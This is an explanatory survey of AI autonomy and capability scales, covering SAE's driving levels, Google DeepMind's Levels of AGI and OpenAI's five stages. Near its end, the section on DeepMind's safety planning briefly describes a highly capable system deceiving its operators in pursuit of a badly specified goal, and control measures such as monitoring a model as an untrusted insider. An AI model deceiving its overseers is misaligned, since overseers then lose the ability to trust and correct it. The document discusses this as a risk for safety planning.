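# Published Autonomy Scales for AI Agents and General AI Systems

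## What an autonomy scale is and where the current ones came from

An autonomy scale is a numbered list of levels that ranks AI systems, usually by how much they do without human involvement. The lowest levels typically describe a tool that a person operates by hand, and the top level describes a system that works alone. AI laboratories, university researchers, software developers and consultancies have published many such scales since 2023. Some use the same label but rank something else, such as a system's skill or the range of tasks it can handle, and nobody has standardized the numbering across scales.

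The same coding assistant can be placed at different levels on different scales. Suppose it takes a developer's plain-English description of a bug, reads and edits the project's files, runs commands on the developer's machine, and asks a question when the right fix depends on the developer's preferences. It would be at level 3 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which places GitHub's Copilot Agent there, among systems that plan and do most of the work but consult the user along the way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, lists advanced AI coding agents beside "A4", the fourth of five levels. On the scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), the assistant may reach only level 2 if it can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) used that reasoning to place agents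 at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, even though they sent email, managed files and ran shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system).

The assistant is the same in all three cases, but its level number affects both buyers and developers. A buyer who hears "level 3" and thinks of Mirsky's scale will expect an agent that recognizes when a task is beyond its abilities and hands the work back. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent instead consults its user about preferences and expertise. For developers, the level works more like a list of features to build. Feng and colleagues call for rich ways of giving feedback at level 3 and approval requests before consequential actions at level 4.

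*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers regulators and risk officers a procedure for sorting agents into three risk tiers, with the level from Feng and colleagues' scale as one input. Level 5 alone puts an agent in the top tier. Levels 3 and 4 only move borderline cases from low risk to medium, but the medium tier adds controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. A company that copied a "2" from a vendor using a different scale could end up without those controls.

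### The vocabulary

Much of the confusion comes from words that people use almost interchangeably. An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, usually through software tools, to carry out a request. For example, a chatbot asked about trains to Leeds prints a timetable, while an agent can open the railway's website and buy the ticket.

In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside one from Anthropic that depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's wording makes independence part of what an agent is. This is a problem for an autonomy scale, because a system that checks in at every step would hardly count as an agent, and the lower levels would have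 little to describe.

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is allowed to. Permission is what a developer, organisation or user allows a system to do without asking, much as a shop may let its staff refund up to £50 without calling the manager. *Separating Capability from Permission* grades the two separately. The capability grade informs the permitted level but does not determine it, so a company can tightly restrict a very capable agent.

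Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. A chess program that beats nine out of ten club players performs well at chess. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do to a given standard. A pocket calculator is good at arithmetic but has almost no generality, while a chatbot that can draft a letter, explain a recipe and translate a menu has a fair amount.

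Autonomy is how far a system operates without involvement from a human or other user. A robot vacuum that cleans the floors while its owner is at work has a good deal of it. Feng and colleagues count other AI agents as possible users, since agents now hand each other work. They also describe autonomy as how far an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, which makes it something a developer chooses. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has less autonomy than a mediocre one left alone with a simple job.

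Agency is how much a system can act on its surroundings, which depends on its tools and on how much the model decides what the program does next. A smart speaker that can unlock the front door has more agency than one that only plays music. Earlier writers often treated agency and autonomy as the same thing. Feng and colleagues, whose own definition of agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, separate the two with an example. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but asks for feedback before it acts has more agency and less autonomy. In practice, this means a developer can change an agent's tools without changing how independently it works, and vice versa.

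### An order without equal steps

The levels on an autonomy scale are ranked, but their order doesn't show how far apart they are. *Agents of Chaos* uses the statistical term for such scales, "ordinal". On some scales the gaps are plainly unequal. Google DeepMind's performance levels, as Lassiter and Bent describe them, have thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, so one step covers forty percentiles and the next covers nine, though the smaller step is not necessarily easier.

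Arithmetic on levels is therefore suspect. An agent at level 1 and an agent at level 5 do not average out to level 3, and a company's move from level 2 to level 3 in a year is no evidence of when it will reach level 4. Liu and colleagues, for example, score each agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve risk dimensions, including autonomy, and take the mean, which treats the steps as equal. Because a mean can hide a serious risk, they also place any agent with at least one 3 in the top tier, whatever its other scores.

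### Undersea robots and cars

Numbered scales of automation are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels run from full human control to full computer control, and the list came to be widely used outside undersea work. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reports Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Shneiderman also finds the same one-dimensional thinking in the best-known scale, the six levels of driving automation from SAE International, the engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry.

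SAE International first published its levels in January 2014. It took most of them from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth for full automation. As SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets them out, the levels divide the work of driving between a person and a machine:

- At level 0 the driver does everything.
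- At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- At level 2 the system handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- At level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system can deal with its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder.
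- At level 5 the restriction to set conditions goes as well, and the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

The set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, are called the "operational design domain". SAE International concedes that who does the driving and where the system can do it are separate questions, which it combined into one set of numbers for simplicity. Describing a feature at levels 1 to 4 properly therefore requires both the level and the domain. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. For this reason SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" and rejects the idea that level 4 is better than level 3. It also forbids fractions such as 2.5. "Nominal" seems too strong, since each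 step from 0 to 4 does give the machine more of the work, but SAE International is right to warn that a higher number does not necessarily mean better technology.

According to SAE International, no complete set of tests can establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. A level 3 car is still level 3 if its driver improperly falls asleep. The US Department of Transportation accepted this arrangement in its 2016 policy. Manufacturers were to determine their own levels under SAE's definitions, and the federal road safety agency would review the choice and tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

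The AI scales borrowed much of this. They took the single line with a person in charge at one end and a machine at the other from Sheridan and Verplank, and the small numbers from SAE. Several also follow SAE in defining a level by who does what. Lassiter and Bent note that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted the SAE levels for their own five levels of agent autonomy. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which ranks AI systems that work with databases and datasets, follows SAE from L0 to L5 and keeps most of the level names, replacing "driving automation" with "autonomy". Mirsky's level 3, where an agent may ask a person to take over, closely resembles SAE's.

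SAE International would have objected to the change from "automation" to "autonomy". It avoids the word "autonomous" on the grounds that a car may depend on outside communication for important functions, and that even the most advanced system obeys its users' commands and does not govern itself. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, which act on somebody's request.

Shneiderman has a more basic objection to all of these scales, which is that a single line from human control to machine control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He thinks good design often provides plenty of both. One of his examples is surgical robots, whose automation lets surgeons make finer cuts than they could by hand. He wants two axes, one for automation and one for human control. His objection is strongest against scales that define autonomy as the absence of the user, because they have no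 obvious place for an agent that works alone for hours but lets its user stop it, inspect the work and change course at any moment. It is weaker against scales that rank performance, which don't address control.

### The scales by date

These are the main scales and families of scales, with their publishers and the number of levels in each:

- 2023: Google DeepMind, Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). Five levels of performance and five of autonomy, not counting a level 0 without AI.
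- 2024: OpenAI, stages on the way to AGI. Five levels.
- 2024: LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Six levels.
- 2025: Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Five levels.
- 2025: Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington, user roles. Five levels.
- Various years since 2023: ladders for AI coding, from several publishers, with no agreed number of levels.
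- Various years since 2023: enterprise maturity models, which describe in stages how far an organisation has got in adopting AI, from consultancies and cloud vendors. Again the number varies.

AI companies' safety levels, such as the AI Safety Levels (ASL) in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, grade how much risk a model poses and which safeguards it requires, not how independently it works, so they do not belong on this list. They do use autonomy as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2024 policy associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. But agents with different levels of autonomy can pose similar risks. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that earns money entirely by itself ranks at level 5 and one that needs a person's approval to do so ranks at level 4, but the two are about equally dangerous if approval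 takes one click.

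## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: performance, generality and autonomy

Google DeepMind introduced two scales in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023). One ranks AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. The other ranks how people and the system share the work. A later version, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and Morris and colleagues revised the text again in September 2025.

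*Levels of AGI* aims to provide a common vocabulary for comparing models, assessing their risks and measuring progress towards AGI. Shane Legg, one of its eight authors, had helped to popularise the term "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001. He used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, including Legg's, and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses.

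### The six principles

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. What matters is what a system can do, however it does it. AGI therefore need not be conscious or think as people do. Nor need it rival the human brain in complexity, which the physicist Mark Gubrud made part of the definition when coining the term in 1997.
2. Count both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots already were AGI, because they could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues answer that a model that writes code or does maths unreliably is not yet good enough at them.
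3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, one of five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, would make a system more general, but AGI does not depend on it.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of the workplace. The authors see a problem here for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by "economically valuable work", since a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value.
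5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, which researchers call "ecological validity", even if simpler tasks are easier to score.
6. Describe a path to AGI and not a single finishing line.

The sixth principle clears up some old disputes because rival definitions of AGI fit different levels of the same scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, Legg's at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Two people arguing over whether AGI exists may therefore disagree only about which level to call AGI, not about what the machines can do.

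### The matrix

The matrix has performance levels as rows and generality as columns. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The authors rated the example systems in 2023 and describe the ratings as approximate.

| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
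|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
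| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | None in 2023; the authors call this cell artificial superintelligence, or ASI |

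A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and might be Expert or even Superhuman at some of them. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including maths and getting facts right. They therefore appear in both the narrow and general columns, and count as Emerging AGI overall.

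The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the thresholds harder to meet than they may sound. A program that translates Finnish badly could fall short of Competent even though it outperforms almost everyone, since so few people know any Finnish. The comparison group also changes from unskilled people at Emerging to skilled people at Competent.

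Morris and colleagues do not always keep to their own reference group. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. This compares it with people in general and is weak evidence that it outperforms nine out of ten people who can draw. They withhold the Exceptional rating because DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced garbled text.

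The same example shows a tension between two of the principles. "Levels of AGI" suggests that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. The program stays at Expert if potential counts (principle 4), but it would drop to Competent under principle 5, which calls for benchmarks that approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. A published rating is hard to interpret unless it comes with a note of who operated the system.

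"Levels of AGI" predicts that ASI, the top level in the general column, will be able to do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. The paper argues that a system with such an ability outperforms every human at it by definition. The percentile scale can't be applied to these abilities because there are no human scores for comparison.

### How many tasks are "most"?

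Suppose that testers give a system 100 tasks. It reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 95 of them, the 90th percentile on 70 and the 99th percentile on 40. (The counts overlap, since any task on which it reaches the 99th percentile also counts towards the lower thresholds.)

Its level depends on the share of tasks that counts as "most". Call that share *q*. The system gets the highest level whose threshold it meets on at least *q* of the tasks:

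| Share required (*q*) | The system's level |
|---|---|
| More than 50%, up to 70% | 3, Expert AGI |
| More than 70%, up to 95% | 2, Competent AGI |
| More than 95% | 1, Emerging AGI, if it at least matches an unskilled person on enough tasks |

It can't be Exceptional on any ordinary reading, because 40 out of 100 tasks is not most of them. But the same test results could fit any of the three levels below that.

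Morris and colleagues leave *q* open as a research question. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example, which would make the system Competent. In the same paragraph, however, they write that testers can assume a system has a given level if it passes the majority of the benchmark at that level. A bare-majority threshold would make the same system Expert. The difference matters because they expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption and job displacement.

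A system's rating depends on the list of tasks as much as on the share required. Suppose the testers add 30 tasks that the system does worse than the median skilled adult. It now reaches the 50th percentile on 95 of 130 tasks, or 73%, and the 90th percentile on 70 of 130, or 54%. Under a 90% rule it falls from Competent to Emerging, although the system hasn't changed. Under a bare-majority rule it stays at Expert. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so any rating would need to include a date and a task list.

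"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, to count as general. The example system, which reaches the 50th percentile on 95 of 100 tasks, might not qualify as Competent AGI if learning a new skill is among the five it misses. The paper's third principle suggests it would not, since it makes metacognitive abilities a prerequisite for generality.

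### Revisions, and ratings that stayed the same

The most visible change since 2023 is the name of level 4, originally "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) because they thought the word described the level better. Morris and colleagues adopted the new name that September. The threshold is still the 99th percentile, so "Virtuoso AGI" in an older paper means the same as "Exceptional AGI" in a newer one.

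In the 2023 abstract, the authors hoped that their levels would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving had been. The 2024 conference abstract omits that sentence, but the comparison remains in the body of the paper. There, under the sixth principle, the authors credit SAE's driving levels with clarifying discussions of policy and progress. They also became less definite about where a fully self-driving car belongs. In the earlier text they classed it as probably Superhuman Narrow AI, with a footnote allowing for the level below, while in the 2025 revision they place it at level 4 or 5.

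The 2025 revision also has a paragraph on testing metacognition that the 2023 text lacks. It calls for tests of whether a system can learn new skills, knows when to ask for help and can work out what people are thinking.

The 2025 revision did not change the ratings of named systems. It still describes the leading language models as they were in September 2023, and its matrix still lists no general system above Emerging. These entries are a historical record and do not show how the systems of 2026 would rate.

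Later work from the same laboratory shows how badly some of them have aged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compared two Gemini models with people on two tests. One was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. The other was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. They expressed each result as a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average:

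| Model | Maths (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 3 Pro's results correspond to roughly the 99th percentile in maths and the 68th in visual reasoning. Maths was one of the subjects that kept language models at the Emerging level in 2023.

These figures aren't enough to give Gemini 3 Pro a level, and Morris, Altman and colleagues don't assign one. Two tests don't cover a wide range of tasks, and the researchers include them only to illustrate their method. The AIME is also too easy to separate the top levels. It has 15 questions, and the researchers use a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Some contestants get every question right, so no machine can outperform all of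 them.

Three later papers do not provide new tests of real systems against DeepMind's levels. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains and finds that strengths in some compensate for deep weaknesses in others, but it uses its own scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents DeepMind's newer cognitive framework, calls the levels a first step and profiles only hypothetical systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that systems from around 2024 reach only Emerging AGI, but they are repeating Morris and colleagues' rating and ran no new test.

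### Only two values for generality

The matrix has five levels of performance above zero but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast an AI agent's impact needs to know how general it is. They propose their own graded scale. Iason Gabriel himself works at Google DeepMind. Lassiter and Bent adopt the Morris scheme in their survey of agent definitions but also report this criticism.

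The two columns do not distinguish a system that excels at one task from one that excels at dozens. The system in the worked example reaches the 99th percentile on 40 tasks out of 100, which is too few for Exceptional AGI. If this strength appears in the matrix at all, it falls under Exceptional Narrow AI, beside Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Yet a system that outperforms nearly every specialist at 40 kinds of work would affect an economy far more than a chess computer did.

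Morris and colleagues have a partial defence in their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, since a range can be wider or narrower. They also ask developers to report a model's mixture of performance levels in its documentation. A developer who published the counts (95, 70 and 40) would supply most of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want, but people quote the label without the counts.

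The nearest thing to a reply is the 2026 paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues, and Gabriel is one of its authors. They treat a system's AGI level as a floor of general capability, with "spikes" of greater ability rising above it. They call an uneven system "jagged" and propose to publish its jaggedness alongside its level. Their jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores across *N* tasks:

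*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Here *z*ᵢ is the score on task *i* and *z̄* is the average over all the tasks. Each score is capped, for instance at −3 and 3, so that one extreme superhuman result can't outweigh the rest. A system that scores the same on every task has a *J* of 0, whether its scores are high or low. On the two tests above, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average score of 0.49 and a *J* of 1.50, while Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and a *J* of 0.91. The newer model is better and more even, mainly because it improved so much at the visual puzzles.

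This helps, but "floor" isn't quite the right word for the original rule. Strictly, a floor is the worst result on any task. The example system does worse than the median skilled adult on five tasks, so its strict floor is below Competent, even though it counts as Competent under a 90% rule. The 2026 paper also concedes much of the objection. Its authors think that a system with a Competent floor and the right spikes could replace workers in some sectors before anyone builds Expert AGI. If so, the level alone doesn't reliably predict a system's effects, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued.

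### Autonomy as a choice of role

Morris and colleagues put autonomy in a separate table from the matrix. They define autonomy as the style of interaction between people and the AI, so each level describes a role the AI plays. For each role, they list the capabilities that make it possible or likely and some risks it brings.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks |
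|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | Human controls the task and automates routine parts | Search engine, grammar checker | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents, generating code | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
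| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training against a chess program, socialising with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person, rapid societal change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while a human guides it or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui, mass job losses, decline of human exceptionalism |
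| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet unlocked) | Likely: Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Both scales run from 0 to 5 and have a level called "Expert", which is level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy. "DeepMind's level 4" could mean a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults or one that leads while a person helps. "Agent", the name of autonomy level 5, is also much narrower here than in ordinary use. A program that books a train ticket and asks before paying is an AI agent in the usual sense, but it is far below autonomy level 5.

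In "Levels of AGI", a capability level unlocks a role for AI when people could, or probably would, successfully deploy and adopt AI in that role. The capability level does not determine which role the AI takes, because designers and users choose among the available roles by weighing safety, the task and the interface.

Chess programs show that a system can be used at different levels of autonomy without any change in its performance. Morris and colleagues rate Stockfish, a free chess program, as Superhuman, the highest level of performance. A player who trains with a chess program is using it as a Collaborator, which is autonomy level 3. The same player could use it as a Tool, just to check one move after a game.

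People may also want no AI at all, however good it becomes. "Levels of AGI" gives the example of a fully self-driving car. A learner still needs a car without automation to practise in, and an examiner needs one for the driving test. Enthusiasts may enjoy driving, and a person may have to take the wheel when the sensors fail in extreme weather.

Developers can also err by giving a system more autonomy than its abilities support, as with the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which had powerful tools but a poor sense of their own limits. Percentile scores on maths or coding tests do not measure metacognitive skills such as knowing when to ask for help, which Morris and colleagues think an AI may need to work well as a Collaborator, Expert or Agent.

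Narrow systems generally need a higher level of performance than general ones to take on the same role. The Consultant role, for example, becomes likely with either Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI, even though Emerging is two levels below Expert. *Levels of AGI* explains that general systems perform unevenly across tasks. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can use it for those.

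The top of the table fits less well. It lists only general systems as likely to unlock full autonomy, yet *Levels of AGI* classes a car that drives itself anywhere as narrow AI. The thresholds seem to describe assistants with open-ended work rather than machines with a single job. *Levels of AGI* also treats it as implicit in level 5 that the AI acts in an aligned way (roughly, as people intend) without continuous oversight, and that it knows when to consult a human. But misalignment is the first risk the paper lists for that level. A misaligned system that nobody supervises would pose that risk without meeting the definition of level 5.

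Shneiderman's objection to single-line scales also applies in part. "Levels of AGI" treats his view as compatible with its own because it describes partnerships, whereas Sheridan and colleagues described how much control people hand over to computers. Its roles do describe working together in more detail than the older scales did. But its table still runs from a human who does everything to a fully autonomous AI, with no separate measure of how much control the human keeps.

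### Risks that change with the level

"Levels of AGI" ties risks to capability as well as autonomy. Below Expert AGI, it predicts that most harm will come from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, job displacement becomes a concern, although a more capable system also makes fewer mistakes. The paper describes extreme risks, including threats to humanity's existence, as most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and ASI. For instance, a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a goal they specified badly.

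The placement of particular risks at particular levels is based on judgement rather than experiment. "Levels of AGI" calls for a fuller analysis and notes that the order in which a system acquires its skills can matter. A system that masters chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics may be dangerous even at a modest overall level. The paper also suggests that a future AGI benchmark include items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, to connect levels with safeguards.

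"Levels of AGI" leans towards having an AGI benchmark test dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, because most of these skills also have good uses and testers can run the tests in a closed environment. The drawback is that malicious developers could train their own models to score well on a public test.

### Who uses the levels

Other researchers have borrowed parts of the scheme. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses the matrix to lay out a path from Emerging to Expert AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) draws on the six principles to define three levels of its own, from "embryonic" to "ultimate". Its top level requires an AI that can improve itself without any human intervention, which makes independence part of the definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues had kept the two separate.

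The most consequential use of the levels is in DeepMind's own safety planning. Shah and colleagues describe the laboratory's technical approach to preventing AI from causing severe harm to humanity. They plan around Exceptional AGI, a system that performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They choose this level "for illustrative purposes", because different harms depend on different capabilities and do not all begin at the same level.

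The choice still helps define the plan's scope. The plan covers chatbots, agents, systems that develop concepts people do not easily understand, and AI that helps with AI research. It leaves for later both superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift as it learns during deployment. It focuses on misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, and on misalignment, where the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.

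Human supervision alone isn't enough for such a capable system, because a reviewer often can't tell whether work at the 99th percentile is right. Shah and colleagues want AI to help check the work, for example by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. They think people could oversee systems moderately more capable than themselves this way, though perhaps not a superintelligence. As a second line of defence, they would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

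Much depends on whether DeepMind would have time to adapt between Exceptional AGI and ASI. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, so the laboratory should have warning of more dangerous systems. But they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research, in which case even small steps could follow one another in very little calendar time. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. This works only if safety research keeps pace, and they admit that the long-run balance is hard to predict.

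Under its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind tests models for specific dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and adds safeguards against misuse when the results show they are needed. A model's AGI level does not itself trigger any of these safeguards. Testing specific capabilities makes sense for uneven systems, since a model could be dangerous at hacking while still Emerging overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues want laboratories to track the general floor too, because a complex attack takes reasoning and planning as well as specialist knowledge, and a rising floor may give early warning that a model can combine them.

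## OpenAI's five stages from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI's scale also has five levels. The company's leaders presented it to employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and the public learned of it two days later from Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, which cited a company spokesperson. According to the article, executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show the levels to investors and other outsiders and collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and they might adjust the levels over time.

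The public wording is therefore second-hand. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), OpenAI posted on X on 23 July that it was "developing levels to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and would share more soon. The post didn't define any of the levels. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some details in talks and interviews that autumn. Google DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, had published a paper with a threshold for each performance level and reasons for many of their ratings.

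### Two wordings for each level

Two versions of the levels are public. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* printed the one-line definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. Bloomberg's own article described several of the levels in more detail, and some are much harder to reach under its descriptions.

| Level | One-line definition | Fuller description | What the level names |
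|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 | An interface |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools | A skill |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user | A mode of operation |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | An output |
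| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | No further detail | A scale of work |

The term "chatbot" describes a way of using a system, in which the user types something and the program replies. OpenAI's one-line definition of level 1 sets no standard for the quality of the conversation. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions, would fit the definition, although OpenAI obviously had ChatGPT in mind.

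Level 2 does set a standard. "Human-level" doesn't specify which human, but the fuller description compares the system with someone who has a doctorate but no tools, and only on "basic" tasks. The standard may therefore be lower than it sounds, since a chemist without a computer, a laboratory or reference books can't do much of a chemist's job. Axios warned at the time that "human-level problem solving" might prove as hard to define as AGI itself.

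A program that sends a single email might meet the one-line definition of level 3. The fuller description requires several days of action. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), Altman told Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investment firm, about agents that take on longer tasks, interact repeatedly with an environment, work together and ask people for help when they need it. On his account, a level 3 agent does not have to manage entirely without help.

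"Several days" can mean elapsed time or an amount of human work. Bloomberg's description of systems that spend several days acting suggests elapsed time. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2024, Altman spoke of an agent doing the equivalent of several days of human effort, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). By Altman's measure, an agent that does three days of an accountant's work in forty minutes would qualify and one that takes three days to do a morning's work would not, while Bloomberg's wording seems to imply the reverse.

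The two wordings of level 4 differ even more. One requires an AI that can "aid in invention", which a good search engine can do, while the other requires an AI that comes up with innovations itself. Altman described a more demanding version in the Y Combinator interview, comparing a level 4 system to a scientist who can explore a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period and work out what is going on.

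Altman called level 5 "slightly amorphous" and described it as doing the same thing as level 4 at the scale of a whole company. The difficulty depends on the company, which could be a two-person bakery or a car manufacturer. Tan said the levels seemed "fractal", because several agents that correct one another's work already resemble a very small organisation.

Axios noted that none of the five definitions mentions autonomy, by which it meant an AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. It said the same of Google DeepMind's levels. This is true of DeepMind's performance levels, but DeepMind's researchers had a separate table for autonomy, with a fully autonomous AI at the top. OpenAI has one list, and only level 3 deals directly with how long a system works without its user. An AI could move between the other levels without any change in how closely people supervise it.

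### Altman puts o1 at level 2

At the July meeting, OpenAI's executives told employees that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They also demonstrated a GPT-4 research project that OpenAI thought showed some human-like reasoning, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source. In September the company released a preview of o1, a model that plans its approach to a problem before it answers.

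At a T-Mobile event that month, Altman said o1 had taken OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second, as Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reports. About two weeks later, at the developer conference, he said OpenAI had "clearly" reached the second stage with o1.

He gave no test result for the upgrade. He said that o1 was very smart and could do impressive tasks. Latent Space quotes him as saying "Python tasks", but the transcript of *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), a video commentary on the announcement, has "cognitive tasks". The second version makes more sense as an argument for level 2, since writing Python code is only one kind of problem solving.

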